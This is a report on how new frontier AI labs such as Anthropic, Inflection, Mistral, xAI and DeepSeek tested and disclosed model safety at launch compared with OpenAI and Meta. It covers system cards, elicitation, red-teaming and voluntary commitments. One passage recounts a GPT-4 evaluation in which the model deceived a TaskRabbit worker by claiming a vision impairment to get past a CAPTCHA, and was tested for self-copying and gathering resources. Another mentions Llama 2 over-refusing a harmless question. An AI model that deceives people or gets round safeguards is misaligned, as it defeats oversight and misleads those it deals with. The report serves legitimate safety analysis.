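# Safety practices of new AI labs that reached the frontier quickly

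## What counts as a new frontier lab, and what it can publish at launch

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models about as capable as the best available at the time. A single general-purpose model can write, program, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer. At the start of 2021 only a few companies worked at or near that level, chiefly OpenAI, Google with its sister company DeepMind, and Meta (then Facebook). Since then, companies founded in the United States, France and China have trained models close to the best, and most released something to the public within a year of founding.

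Over the same years, the older labs developed safety practices for each release. They test models for dangerous abilities, ask outsiders to attack the models, and publicly report on the results. A model's capacity for harm depends on its abilities and safeguards, however old the company is. So it matters whether a lab that catches up in ability within months also catches up in testing and disclosure.

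### New entrants and incumbents

The boundary of the frontier is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, includes any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the state of the art. This fairly broad definition suits a study of labs that caught up quickly, because a capability that worried testers when one company reached it is still a concern when a second company reaches it months later.

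A new entrant is a lab founded in 2021 or later that trains its own general-purpose models and has released one near the frontier. The definition leaves out companies that build products on somebody else's model. It also leaves out Magic, a coding startup with a published safety policy, because Magic had not yet deployed a frontier model, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An incumbent is a lab that was already at the frontier when the new entrant launched. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta count as incumbents throughout this report.

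Anthropic started as a new entrant and became an incumbent. Former OpenAI employees founded it in January 2021, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan described it as "an AI safety and research company" (Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*). It was still a newcomer when it first offered its Claude models to the public in March 2023. Its change of status has no exact date, but by 2024 Claude was one of the models that younger labs had to match. Counting Anthropic as a newcomer for the whole period would make the group look more careful than its other members were.

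| Lab | Country | Founded | First public release | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | January 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | 26 |
| MiniMax | China | December 2021 | Glow, a chat app, October 2022 | 10 |
| Inflection | United States | March 2022 | Pi, a chatbot, May 2023 | 14 |
| Moonshot | China | March 2023 | Kimi, a chatbot, October 2023 | 7 |
| xAI | United States | March 2023 | Grok, a chatbot, November 2023 | 8 |
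| 01.AI | China | March 2023 | Yi, open models, November 2023 | 8 |
| Mistral | France | April 2023 | Mistral 7B, an open model, September 2023 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | China | July 2023 | DeepSeek Coder, an open model, November 2023 | 4 |

Some of these dates are firmer than others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) fixes Claude's release at 14 March. For Inflection, SiliconANGLE (2022) reported a launch in March 2022, and the co-founder Reid Hoffman, writing for the venture firm Greylock, puts the founding in "early 2022". The remaining months are the commonly reported ones, and a few would move by a month or more if one counted from the public announcement instead of the incorporation; xAI, for instance, announced itself only in July 2023. (xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became part of SpaceX in February 2026 and later took the name SpaceXAI. It appears here as xAI throughout.)

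All five labs founded in 2023 released something publicly within eight months. Anthropic took more than three times as long, partly by choice. It finished training a first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, citing a need for more safety testing and a wish not to set off a race. A first release also does not by itself put a lab at the frontier. Mistral 7B was a small model and DeepSeek Coder a specialised one, and both companies came close to the best models only later. The right-hand column therefore shows how soon each lab had a product that could have come with safety documents, but it is a poor guide to how soon the lab had a dangerous product.

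Not every new lab kept competing at the frontier. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three co-founders and other staff. Fortune (2024) reported that Inflection was moving away from the consumer version of Pi, less than a year after launching it.

### Why a follower can be fast

A new lab can learn much of what the pioneers had to discover by reading papers, hiring experienced people and studying other labs' models. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and later papers from OpenAI and DeepMind set out how much data and computing power a model of a given size needs. New labs could also hire people who had already trained large models. Inflection's early team came from Meta, DeepMind and Google, according to SiliconANGLE, and Forbes reported in *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*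 that the company still had only about 30 employees around the time it launched Pi. Some developers release open weights, the trained parameters of a model, which anyone can then run or alter and which the developer cannot recall. A new lab can study these and build on them. It can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Anyone with enough money can buy computing power, and Inflection raised $225 million from investors in its first months and $1.3 billion the year after.

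These shortcuts differ widely in how much safety practice they provide. A paper on training methods may include a way to make a model refuse harmful requests, but it rarely includes a working test of whether the model can help with biological weapons. Rented chips come with no safety tests. Downloaded weights may come with a document about the original model, but it stops being accurate once somebody trains the weights further. Hired staff are the exception, because people who have run safety tests at one company can run them at the next if the new employer wants them to.

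### What a launch can come with

The basic document is the system card, or model card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Cards vary widely in length and candour. A card may contain little beyond public benchmark scores, or it may describe each safety test in enough detail for an outside expert to criticise it.

The most demanding part of a card is usually the dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with some grave harm. METR found that the most common concerns in company policies were biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some policies add others, such as a model's ability to copy itself across servers and earn enough money to keep running, or to deceive its developers. A test can be as simple as a set of expert questions, or it can be an uplift trial, in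 which one group attempts part of a dangerous task with the model's help, another attempts it without, and the testers compare how far each group gets.

Such results mean little without a baseline, and the choice of baseline directly affects followers. OpenAI's policy is to assess whether a model gives a novice meaningful help towards a known biological threat compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the year is fixed, OpenAI cannot argue that a new model adds no danger because rival models already offer the same help. Other policies leave more room for that argument. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which a company could read more leniently once a competitor's model enables it too. G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, presumes its own model to be below a danger threshold if the model scores lower on relevant benchmarks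 than an outside model that evaluators have already cleared. This sensibly saves effort for a lab some way behind the leaders, but the lab's safety finding then depends on the quality of someone else's test and lapses once the lab catches up.

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model behave harmfully before others do, for example by disguising a forbidden request as fiction. This measures how hard it is to get the model to do something harmful, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether the model is able to do it. A strong model needs good red-teaming results because it could do much more harm than a weak one if its safeguards failed.

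Outsiders can do either kind of testing, and "external testing" can refer to several arrangements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an expert panel grades AI companies, distinguishes independent review of a company's own evaluations, safety testing by outsiders before release, and bounties for people who report flaws. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, and that readers of public material usually cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They propose four levels of assurance for audits, of which the lowest corresponds to the best current practice and the upper two are not yet feasible. By that measure, even a well-documented launch with outside testers offers only modest assurance.

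Unlike all of these, a safety framework applies to the company instead of a single model. It is a published policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), promising to publish frameworks by February 2025. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, but only nine define thresholds of dangerous capability, nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Frameworks also change over time. Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2023) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, after four revisions since February. Judging whether a company kept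 its word at a launch therefore requires the version in force on that day.

### Elicitation, or why a bare score is a lower bound

Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared contain a commitment on elicitation, making it the rarest of the nine elements METR looked for. In elicitation, testers try to bring out the most a model can do by using better prompts, tools, further training or a version of the model that does not refuse.

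Suppose a lab tests its new model on 50 hacking exercises, using the version customers will get. The model refuses 30 exercises, attempts 20 and solves 6, or 12% of the total. The testers then retrain a copy of the model so that it stops refusing. The copy attempts all 50 and solves 14, or 28%. Finally, they give the copy a command line, a search tool and ten tries at each exercise, and it solves 33, or 66%. If the lab's framework requires stronger safeguards at 50%, the lab could release the model based on the 12% result but not the 66% result.

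The 12% is a good measurement of the product on sale, but only a lower bound, possibly a very loose one, on what a determined person could get out of the model. A low score without elicitation therefore doesn't rule out a dangerous capability, whereas a high one is already alarming because more effort could only raise it. The 66% is not the true maximum either, since somebody may find a better set of tools. OpenAI's framework likewise treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

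How far testers should go depends on which attackers they are worried about and how the lab releases the model. Microsoft's framework scales the effort to the resources of the attackers in each scenario. Anthropic's, in the version METR examined, requires at least basic further training to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. If the model stays on the company's servers, an attacker has to get past its refusals with prompts, and the company can watch for attempts. If the weights are open, as they are for many of the newcomers' models, anyone with suitable hardware can carry out the retraining step from the example, so a test that leaves refusals in place measures a safeguard that a capable user can remove. OpenAI's framework accordingly mentions further training as a suitable part of the test when the weights will be public.

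Readers cannot safely compare two companies' scores without knowing how each company obtained them. A newcomer could report 12% in its card and an incumbent 66% for equally dangerous models if the incumbent elicited its model's capabilities more thoroughly, which would make the more careful lab look worse. Elicitation also requires staff time and expertise, which are scarcest at a company of 30 people hurrying towards its first release.

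### Done, published, published by launch day

People who argue about a lab's safety record tend to conflate three questions: whether the lab did the test, whether it published the result, and whether it published by launch day. A lab can test thoroughly and publish nothing, or publish a solid report two months after the model's public release. In its announcement of Claude, for instance, Anthropic mentioned months of careful testing with partner companies but gave no results.

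An outsider who searches a company's website can establish that it has published no test results, but would need more evidence, such as an admission by the company or testimony from staff, to establish that it ran no tests. The Future of Life Institute tries to narrow this gap by surveying companies about practices they have not made public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied for the July 2026 edition. The panel had to judge xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba on the public record alone, so a low mark for testing at one of those four may reflect a lack of testing, a lack of disclosure or both.

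EU and California rules differ on whether a developer must publish its risk findings by the time it releases a model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that providers can use to show they meet the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk promise to complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market and to report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models, but they don't have to make the results public by then. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53 and in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments in a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new frontier model. For risks from models that a company uses only internally, the company must send periodic summaries to a state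 emergency office but doesn't have to publish the findings.

A report published after launch cannot inform the people who have already adopted the model. If the weights are open, it also comes too late for anyone to change the decision to release them. Researchers can still learn from a late report, and a good one may be worth more than a thin one published on time. But prompt publication also gives some evidence that the lab finished its tests before deciding to release. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as a company changes the model or the software around it, so a lab also needs to update the report it publishes at launch.

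### Three channels by which practices could spread

If new labs do come to test and publish as incumbents do, something must have spread the practice to them. *The iron cage revisited* (Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, 1983, reprinted in 2000) names three processes that make organisations in the same field grow alike: compulsion (coercive), imitation (mimetic), and norms that trained staff carry with them (normative).

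Governments can compel an organisation to act, as can anyone else whose approval it needs. If compulsion explains what AI labs do, their practices should change around the dates when laws take effect and stay close to the legal minimum, and labs that a law doesn't cover should lag behind those it does. Large customers and investors can apply similar pressure, less visibly.

An organisation that does not know what good practice looks like copies one that seems successful. This applies well to AI safety testing, because nobody can yet say with confidence which tests predict harm. A lab that imitates would probably adopt the visible parts first, such as a system card with the familiar headings, and be slower to take on work that requires more effort and is less visible, such as elicitation. If the leading labs weaken their pledges, the labs that copy them may do the same.

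In the normative channel, members of a profession learn shared standards and take them from job to job. If this is right, a lab's practices should depend on who founded it and whom it hired, and a lab full of people from safety-minded teams should test and publish before any law requires it to. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but it is only one company, and its founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety, so they were not a random sample of OpenAI's staff. An engineer who left an established lab because its reviews were too slow may also bring that view to a new employer.

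## First launches by new labs, 2021 to 2023

In 2023 neither American nor European law required developers to test language models for dangerous abilities or to publish the results, so each new lab decided for itself what to publish alongside its first model. Established companies faced the same decision at the time, and this section compares the new labs' releases with OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, and Meta's Llama 2, released that July.

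### What OpenAI and Meta published

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and published a system card the same day as part of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company had started recruiting outside experts to test the model in August 2022. More than 50 took part, from fields such as biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity and disinformation. They tried several early versions, some without the safeguards that OpenAI later added.

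To assess whether GPT-4 could help someone build a weapon, the testers put the same questions to it and to search engines and compared how long the research took. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. People without scientific training stood to gain the most. But many answers were too vague to use, longer ones contained more errors, and the testers could not get the model to design a new biochemical substance. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 alone would not be enough to build a weapon, since an attacker also needs materials and a laboratory. The comparison with search engines makes this test a rough precursor of the uplift trial, although OpenAI did not report how many people took part or how long each needed. In cybersecurity, outside specialists found that GPT-4 could explain flaws in short pieces of code and draft convincing phishing emails,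 but was poor at writing working attacks.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, investigated the more speculative danger that a model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC examined whether this system, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. In one exercise, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get help solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

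GPT-4 still failed at the overall task. However, ARC could not train the model further and never tested the version that OpenAI released, which was better in some of the areas that had limited earlier versions. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require both further training and testing the released version. The tests therefore gave OpenAI only a loose lower bound on the model's abilities by release day.

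OpenAI also measured more ordinary misbehaviour. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer forbidden requests, and that it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard test, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. The company withheld GPT-4's size, its training data and almost all other details of how the model was built, citing both competition and safety.

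Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a model with open weights. Before release, more than 350 people, including employees, contractors and staff of outside vendors, tried to get harmful answers from it. Meta tracked how many prompts each tester found per hour that drew a harmful answer. For the smallest model, the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. Separately, three raters judged each of the model's answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts.

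Meta reported much less on dangerous capabilities. It tested whether the model could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, called the findings "marginal", and said it had mitigated them. It gave no method or baseline, so outside experts cannot check these claims.

Meta released Llama 2 in a chat version, which it had trained to refuse harmful requests, and a base version without that training. On one test, the largest base model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the chat version of the same size. A malicious user can avoid the safety training by downloading the base model, a problem that affects open releases in general. Meta advised developers to take extra precautions with the base model, but they can ignore that advice.

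Even the incumbents' safety practices were uneven in mid-2023. Both used large teams of testers, examined weapons and cyberattack risks, and published on the day of release, but neither had specified in advance what result would stop the launch.

### Anthropic's restraint, and its thin launch

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the founders left OpenAI because they wanted an organisation that made all its strategic decisions around one bet (transcribed in the notes of Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, under *Anthropic AI*). As a group at OpenAI, they had already been betting on "scaling plus safety", meaning that they would train ever larger models and treat safety research as part of the same work. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published a week before the company released Claude, explains the founders' reasoning publicly. It says that AI might change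 the world as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps starting within a decade, and that the founders were not confident this would go well.

Anthropic's first two years fit its founders' account of leaving on principle reasonably well, because the company published safety research long before it sold a product, though founders have an obvious interest in giving such an account. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic had people attack models of three sizes and four types. The first type was a plain language model, and the second was the same model instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third used rejection sampling, which means generating several answers and discarding the worse ones. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers gradually change the model itself. Only the fourth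 type became harder to attack at larger sizes, while size made no clear difference for the others.

Anthropic also released the 38,961 attacks it had collected, its instructions to testers, and its statistical methods. Any later lab could use these for free, so a newcomer in 2023 did not have to invent red-teaming from scratch. However, the study concerned offensive and unethical answers more than weapons.

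The decision to hold back Claude is the strongest evidence that Anthropic's founders meant what they said. By not launching before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the company gave up publicity and investment that it could probably have had. It is much less clear whether the delay slowed other labs. In comments on the post *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one commenter credited Anthropic with restraint. Another replied that people at OpenAI had heard about Claude's abilities. This commenter guessed, with about 30% confidence, that a demonstration of Claude had helped prompt OpenAI to build ChatGPT. If that is right, Anthropic gave up the lead without preventing a race.

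Critics have since asked whether the restraint was a lasting policy. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, then abandoned that approach without saying so when they launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024. Anthropic's conduct in 2023 still matched that impression. Claude came out on the same day as GPT-4, which was the stronger model.

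The matching launch dates of Claude and GPT-4 allow an unusually direct comparison, which does not favour Anthropic. OpenAI published a system card with test results, while Anthropic only mentioned its trial with partner companies. Its other evidence was that early customers found Claude much less likely to produce harmful output, as Silicon Republic's *There's a new ChatGPT rival in town and its name is Claude* reported. Customers' impressions are a weak substitute for red-teaming results. ARC disclosed a few days later that it had examined Claude as well as GPT-4, so Claude had undergone more testing than the launch announcement indicated.

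Anthropic published its first model card in July 2023 with Claude 2, reporting tests of bias, truthfulness and harmful answers. Although it had the strongest safety motive of the group, the card came four months after Anthropic's first public release, and OpenAI had documented a model in the same way in March. Anthropic published its safety framework in September.

### Inflection's claims about Pi

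Inflection launched its chatbot Pi on 2 May 2023. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, marketed Pi partly on what it could not do. Kahn (2023), in *DeepMind cofounder's new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, found it "jarring" to hear a founder stress his product's limits when most startups were boasting about abilities. Pi was meant for supportive conversation, as a coach or confidant. This narrow purpose reduces some risks, because users have less reason to try the product for programming or research, but it raises others, such as bad advice to somebody in distress.

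Inflection AI's launch post, *An Inflection point*, called for a "responsible, safety-first approach". In its press release, the company described safety as the most important part of developing Pi and named human feedback and red-teaming as its methods. It gave no results there and did not say how many people had attacked Pi, what they had tried or how often they had succeeded.

In June, Inflection AI published a technical memo with test results for Inflection-1, the model underneath Pi, but not for Pi itself. The company reported that Inflection-1 outperformed GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks and came behind only GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. It also said that adapting the model for Pi had strengthened some of its abilities and suppressed others. Elicitation is meant to bring out suppressed abilities.

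Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* gives a safety team, independent of the product and technical teams, the power to delay a launch or scrap a feature, and commits the company to hiring outside experts for red-teaming. These are sensible rules, and few companies of any size had written down as much. But they describe how Inflection meant to work, and without a published test or a known case of a delayed launch, outsiders could not tell whether the team ever used its power.

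### Mistral 7B and the question of who is responsible

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023 without claiming to have made it safe. It posted a magnet link on Twitter that let people download the model from one another's computers without a central server, so the model would stay available as long as anyone kept sharing it. Mistral 7B had 7 billion parameters and outperformed a version of Meta's Llama 2 nearly twice its size.

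Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, soon compiled a list of 178 questions with the model's answers. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* reported, based on that list and its own tests, that the model would discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing and give instructions for murder and suicide. The model was also inconsistent, explaining how to attack a woman in the street but refusing to explain how to beat a wife and suggesting a therapist. It seems to have picked up some refusals from its training data by accident, since a developer who had deliberately removed every restriction would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

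Röttger objected mainly to Mistral's silence about safety. He told 404 Media that the company had either run no safety tests or decided not to publish them, and that if it wanted to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start. Mistral added a sentence to its release page stating that the model had no moderation mechanism only after Röttger had posted his findings. The same sentence appears in Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1*. It is accurate and useful to developers, and Mistral could easily have included it on the day of release.

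*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) followed in October. It offers developers an optional system prompt, a standing instruction placed before every conversation, that tells the model to avoid harmful content. With this prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in a test. Its score for conversational quality fell from 6.84 to 6.58, compared with 6.38 under Meta's equivalent prompt. The paper also shows Llama 2 refusing to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, a harmless question that Mistral 7B answered correctly. Such over-cautious refusals were a defect of the period, and Meta admitted to them too.

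Jiang and colleagues also tested the model as a filter that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable. Of the items it passed, 99.4% were acceptable, and it passed 95.6% of all acceptable items. On a dataset split evenly between the two, this means it passed about 0.6% of unacceptable items and blocked 4.4% of acceptable ones. These are good results, but Mistral chose the items itself and reported no attempt by skilled attackers to fool the filter. The perfect score on 175 prompts has the same weakness, because Mistral used a fixed list, whereas Meta's testers had months to find new tricks.

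Mistral's optional safety prompt works only when someone includes it. Meta also used safety instructions to get better answers from Llama 2, but it then trained the model on those answers so that the behaviour remained without the instruction. Anthropic found in 2022 that models relying on an instruction did not become harder to attack as they grew, so a prompt that was adequate for a small model in 2023 could not be expected to protect a larger one any better.

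Mistral defended its approach as a matter of principle. "It was not a mistake," co-founder Arthur Mensch said at a conference, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He compared a model to a programming language, which people can use to write both ordinary software and malware. He argued that the best route to safety is a model that can answer anything, with application makers instructing it on what it may answer. In his view, the model's maker should give developers good tools for this, but application makers are responsible for safe distribution. On launch day, Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) had argued that open weights free developers from the "choices and biases" of closed providers and let public institutions inspect models for flaws. By November, Mensch was applying the programming-language comparison to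 the EU's draft AI Act. Willison (2023) quotes him arguing that governments ban malware but do not regulate C, and that nothing in the behaviour of language models justifies treating them differently.

This argument has some merit, because the right limits depend on the use. A tool for content moderators has to process text that a children's tutor should never produce. The company that builds the application knows its users, while the company that trained the model usually doesn't. Mistral 7B was also a small model, and 404 Media acknowledged that much of the information it gave was already on the internet. Meta's base model had no refusal training either, so the practical difference between the two open releases was smaller than it appeared from the headlines.

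The comparison with a programming language fails on an important point, however, because a compiler translates a programmer's own instructions and adds no knowledge of how to attack a bank, whereas Mistral 7B supplied the instructions itself. Mensch's argument also assumes that a responsible company controls the public's access to the model, but anyone who downloads the weights can build their own application. Röttger's complaint holds even if application makers are responsible for safety, because they need to know what the model can do, and they can't learn this from a developer that tests nothing or publishes nothing.

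### Grok, Kimi and DeepSeek's first language model

xAI announced Grok in early November 2023. The company dated its post 3 November, and VentureBeat's *Elon Musk unveils xAI's first product Grok* (2023) reports that Musk released the chatbot to a limited number of users on the 5th. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) the company called it the best it could do with two months of training, and promised that it would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. A willingness to answer was a selling point for xAI, as it was for Mistral.

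The accompanying model card is less than a page long. Its only statement on safety testing is that xAI had worked with early alpha testers to evaluate a version of the model, "including adversarial testing". It does not give the number of testers, their expertise or their findings. The card also warns that the model can invent facts and advises people to check its work.

xAI took considerably more trouble over its claims of ability. Because the model might have seen the standard mathematics benchmarks during training, staff also gave it a Hungarian school-leaving examination published after they had collected their data, and graded the answers by hand. Grok-1 scored 59%, between Claude 2 at 55% and GPT-4 at 68%. This is careful work for a small team in a hurry. The company clearly knew how to design a fair test, and it chose to spend the effort on showing that its model was good at mathematics.

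The announcement did include safety among xAI's research interests, listing the resistance of models to deliberate manipulation and human supervision of AI with the help of AI tools. xAI also promised to work towards "reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use", which implies that such safeguards did not exist yet. Limiting access to a small group of users in the United States gave some protection, since xAI could still withdraw the model. That protection ended on 17 March 2024, when xAI released the weights of Grok-1. *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1* (Asif, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a quiet release of the largest language model yet made public, with only basic software for running it.

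Moonshot launched Kimi Chat in China in October 2023. According to China Daily (2024), the chatbot ran on a model with about 100 billion parameters and could read 200,000 Chinese characters at once. Its selling point was handling long documents, and the next version raised the limit to 2 million characters. Press coverage of a product's features is poor evidence of whether a lab tested it for safety, so this coverage does not show that Moonshot neglected safety testing.

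DeepSeek released its first general-purpose language model, with open weights, at the end of November 2023. The paper describing the model, which includes a section on safety evaluation, followed in January 2024, about five weeks after the model's release.

### What might explain the differences

The table sets out what each developer had made public by the day of release, with later documents marked as such.

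| Launch | Internal safety tests | Outside red-teaming | Dangerous-capability results | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Results | Over 50 experts | Weapons, cyber, self-copying | No |
| Claude, March 2023 | Mentioned, no results | Not mentioned; customer trial only | No | No; September 2023 |
| Pi, May 2023 | Mentioned, no results | Not specified | No | No; separate safety policy |
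| Llama 2, July 2023 | Results | Contractors and vendors among 350 testers | Brief summary | No |
| Mistral 7B, September 2023 | No; 175 prompts in October | No | No | No |
| Kimi Chat, October 2023 | Not established | Not established | Not established | No |
| Grok-1, November 2023 | No results | Alpha testers, no results | No | No |
| DeepSeek LLM, November 2023 | Safety section in January 2024 | Not established | Not established | No |

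The clearest difference is in reporting on dangerous capabilities. Both incumbents reported something on launch day, while Anthropic, Inflection, Mistral and xAI reported nothing. By Meta's standard, Grok-1 and Inflection-1 were capable enough to test. Meta tested the largest Llama 2 model for help with weapons, and in xAI's comparison that model scored 68.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination. Inflection-1 scored 72.7% and Grok-1 scored 73.0%, though both were far below GPT-4's 86.4%. Mistral 7B scored about 60%, so there is a stronger case that it was too weak to need such tests.

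Founders of new labs evidently did not bring a fixed set of safety habits from their former employers. Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta, and Inflection's chief executive came from DeepMind, yet Inflection advertised its safeguards while Mistral advertised the absence of them. Mistral launched two months after Meta published its work with 350 testers. Anthropic differs in why its founders left their previous company, but even Anthropic launched with fewer published results than that company had. A later section covers more cases of staff moving between labs.

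Business models fit the record better, at least for the style of safeguards, because each company's attitude to refusals suited its market. Inflection wanted people to confide in Pi, so an abusive or reckless answer would have damaged the product. Anthropic sold to businesses that valued predictability. Mistral's customers were developers who wanted control, and xAI sought users who found other chatbots prim. But no customer in 2023 was asking whether a chatbot could help make a pathogen, which may be why commercial pressure produced content filters but no published weapons tests.

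Open release does not explain the differences in testing and documentation. Llama 2 was open and had the largest red team of all, while Grok-1 was closed at launch and had almost no documentation. If anything, a company releasing an open model has more reason to test it first, because it cannot recall the model afterward.

Differences in safety work before launch may partly reflect how much time labs had rather than their values. OpenAI's outside testing started seven months before release. Mistral and xAI were so young at launch that neither could have tested for that long without delaying release. Anthropic and Inflection took longer to launch, and both had at least some safety work to report. But a shortage of time doesn't explain why a lab would say nothing about testing, because even a lab that has done none can say so.

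These findings rest on the first launches of six new companies, and the evidence on two of them is thin. The explanations also overlap, because Anthropic was the oldest and most safety-focused of the group and also kept its model weights closed. With so few cases, one careful launch by a young open-weight lab would overturn most of the ranking. Outside pressure also changed during 2023, since Anthropic and Inflection made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July, before Mistral and xAI had released anything.

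## Voluntary commitments and what newcomers did with them, 2023 to 2025

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. They promised to red-team their models for biological, cyber and other dangers with the help of independent experts, and to publish a report on each major new model, including its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. Neither Anthropic's Claude nor Inflection's Pi had come with such a report that spring. The companies also promised to share information about risks, guard unreleased weights against theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, develop watermarks for AI-generated sound and images, research harms to society, and use AI against problems such as climate change.

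### Which models the White House texts covered

Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien (2023) described this explicit focus on frontier models as notable.

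Focusing on the strongest models made sense for previously unseen dangers, which would probably appear there first, but it left out labs behind the frontier. Inflection had reported in June that its best model came behind GPT-4, so that model was exempt. A lab could stay a few months behind the frontier for years without the commitments requiring it to red-team any of its models.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company far behind its rivals therefore still had to test each real advance, but not the models it already sold. The White House also loosened the wording on tests. The July signatories had to pay significant attention to a list of dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks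 and self-replication, while the September signatories had to do so only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", so a company could decide that a danger did not concern it.

All eight companies that signed in September were founded before 2021, so none of the new frontier labs signed the version whose wording suited followers. Anthropic and Inflection had signed the July text, and Mistral and xAI signed neither text.

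### How the White House signatories scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored these fifteen companies and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the White House text, then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about three-quarters. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

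The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, then Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Cohere, a Canadian company founded in 2019, scored 43%, and Inflection scored 37%. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models, but only five reported safety evaluations.

The companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 23%, which comes from crediting Palantir with full marks where the text gives it none.) Companies have some reason to keep security arrangements secret, but Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had disclosed something on each of the three security indicators.

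Inflection's 37% amounts to 11 points out of 30. Four of them came from watermarking, where companies that made no audio or image models automatically received full marks. Inflection earned another point for giving its trust and safety team real authority, which only Google matched. It scored zero on all three red-teaming indicators, although it had named red-teaming as one of its main methods when it launched Pi. Cohere earned a point for external red-teaming and five of the seven points for public reporting, where Inflection earned three.

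A zero means that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence of compliance, so it does not prove that a company broke a commitment. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything about their models. The researchers also assessed each company's flagship model whether or not the commitments covered it. Inflection could have scored zero on red-teaming without violating the July text. It had also largely stopped competing at the frontier by the time it was scored.

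Wang and colleagues found that the July signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for non-members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

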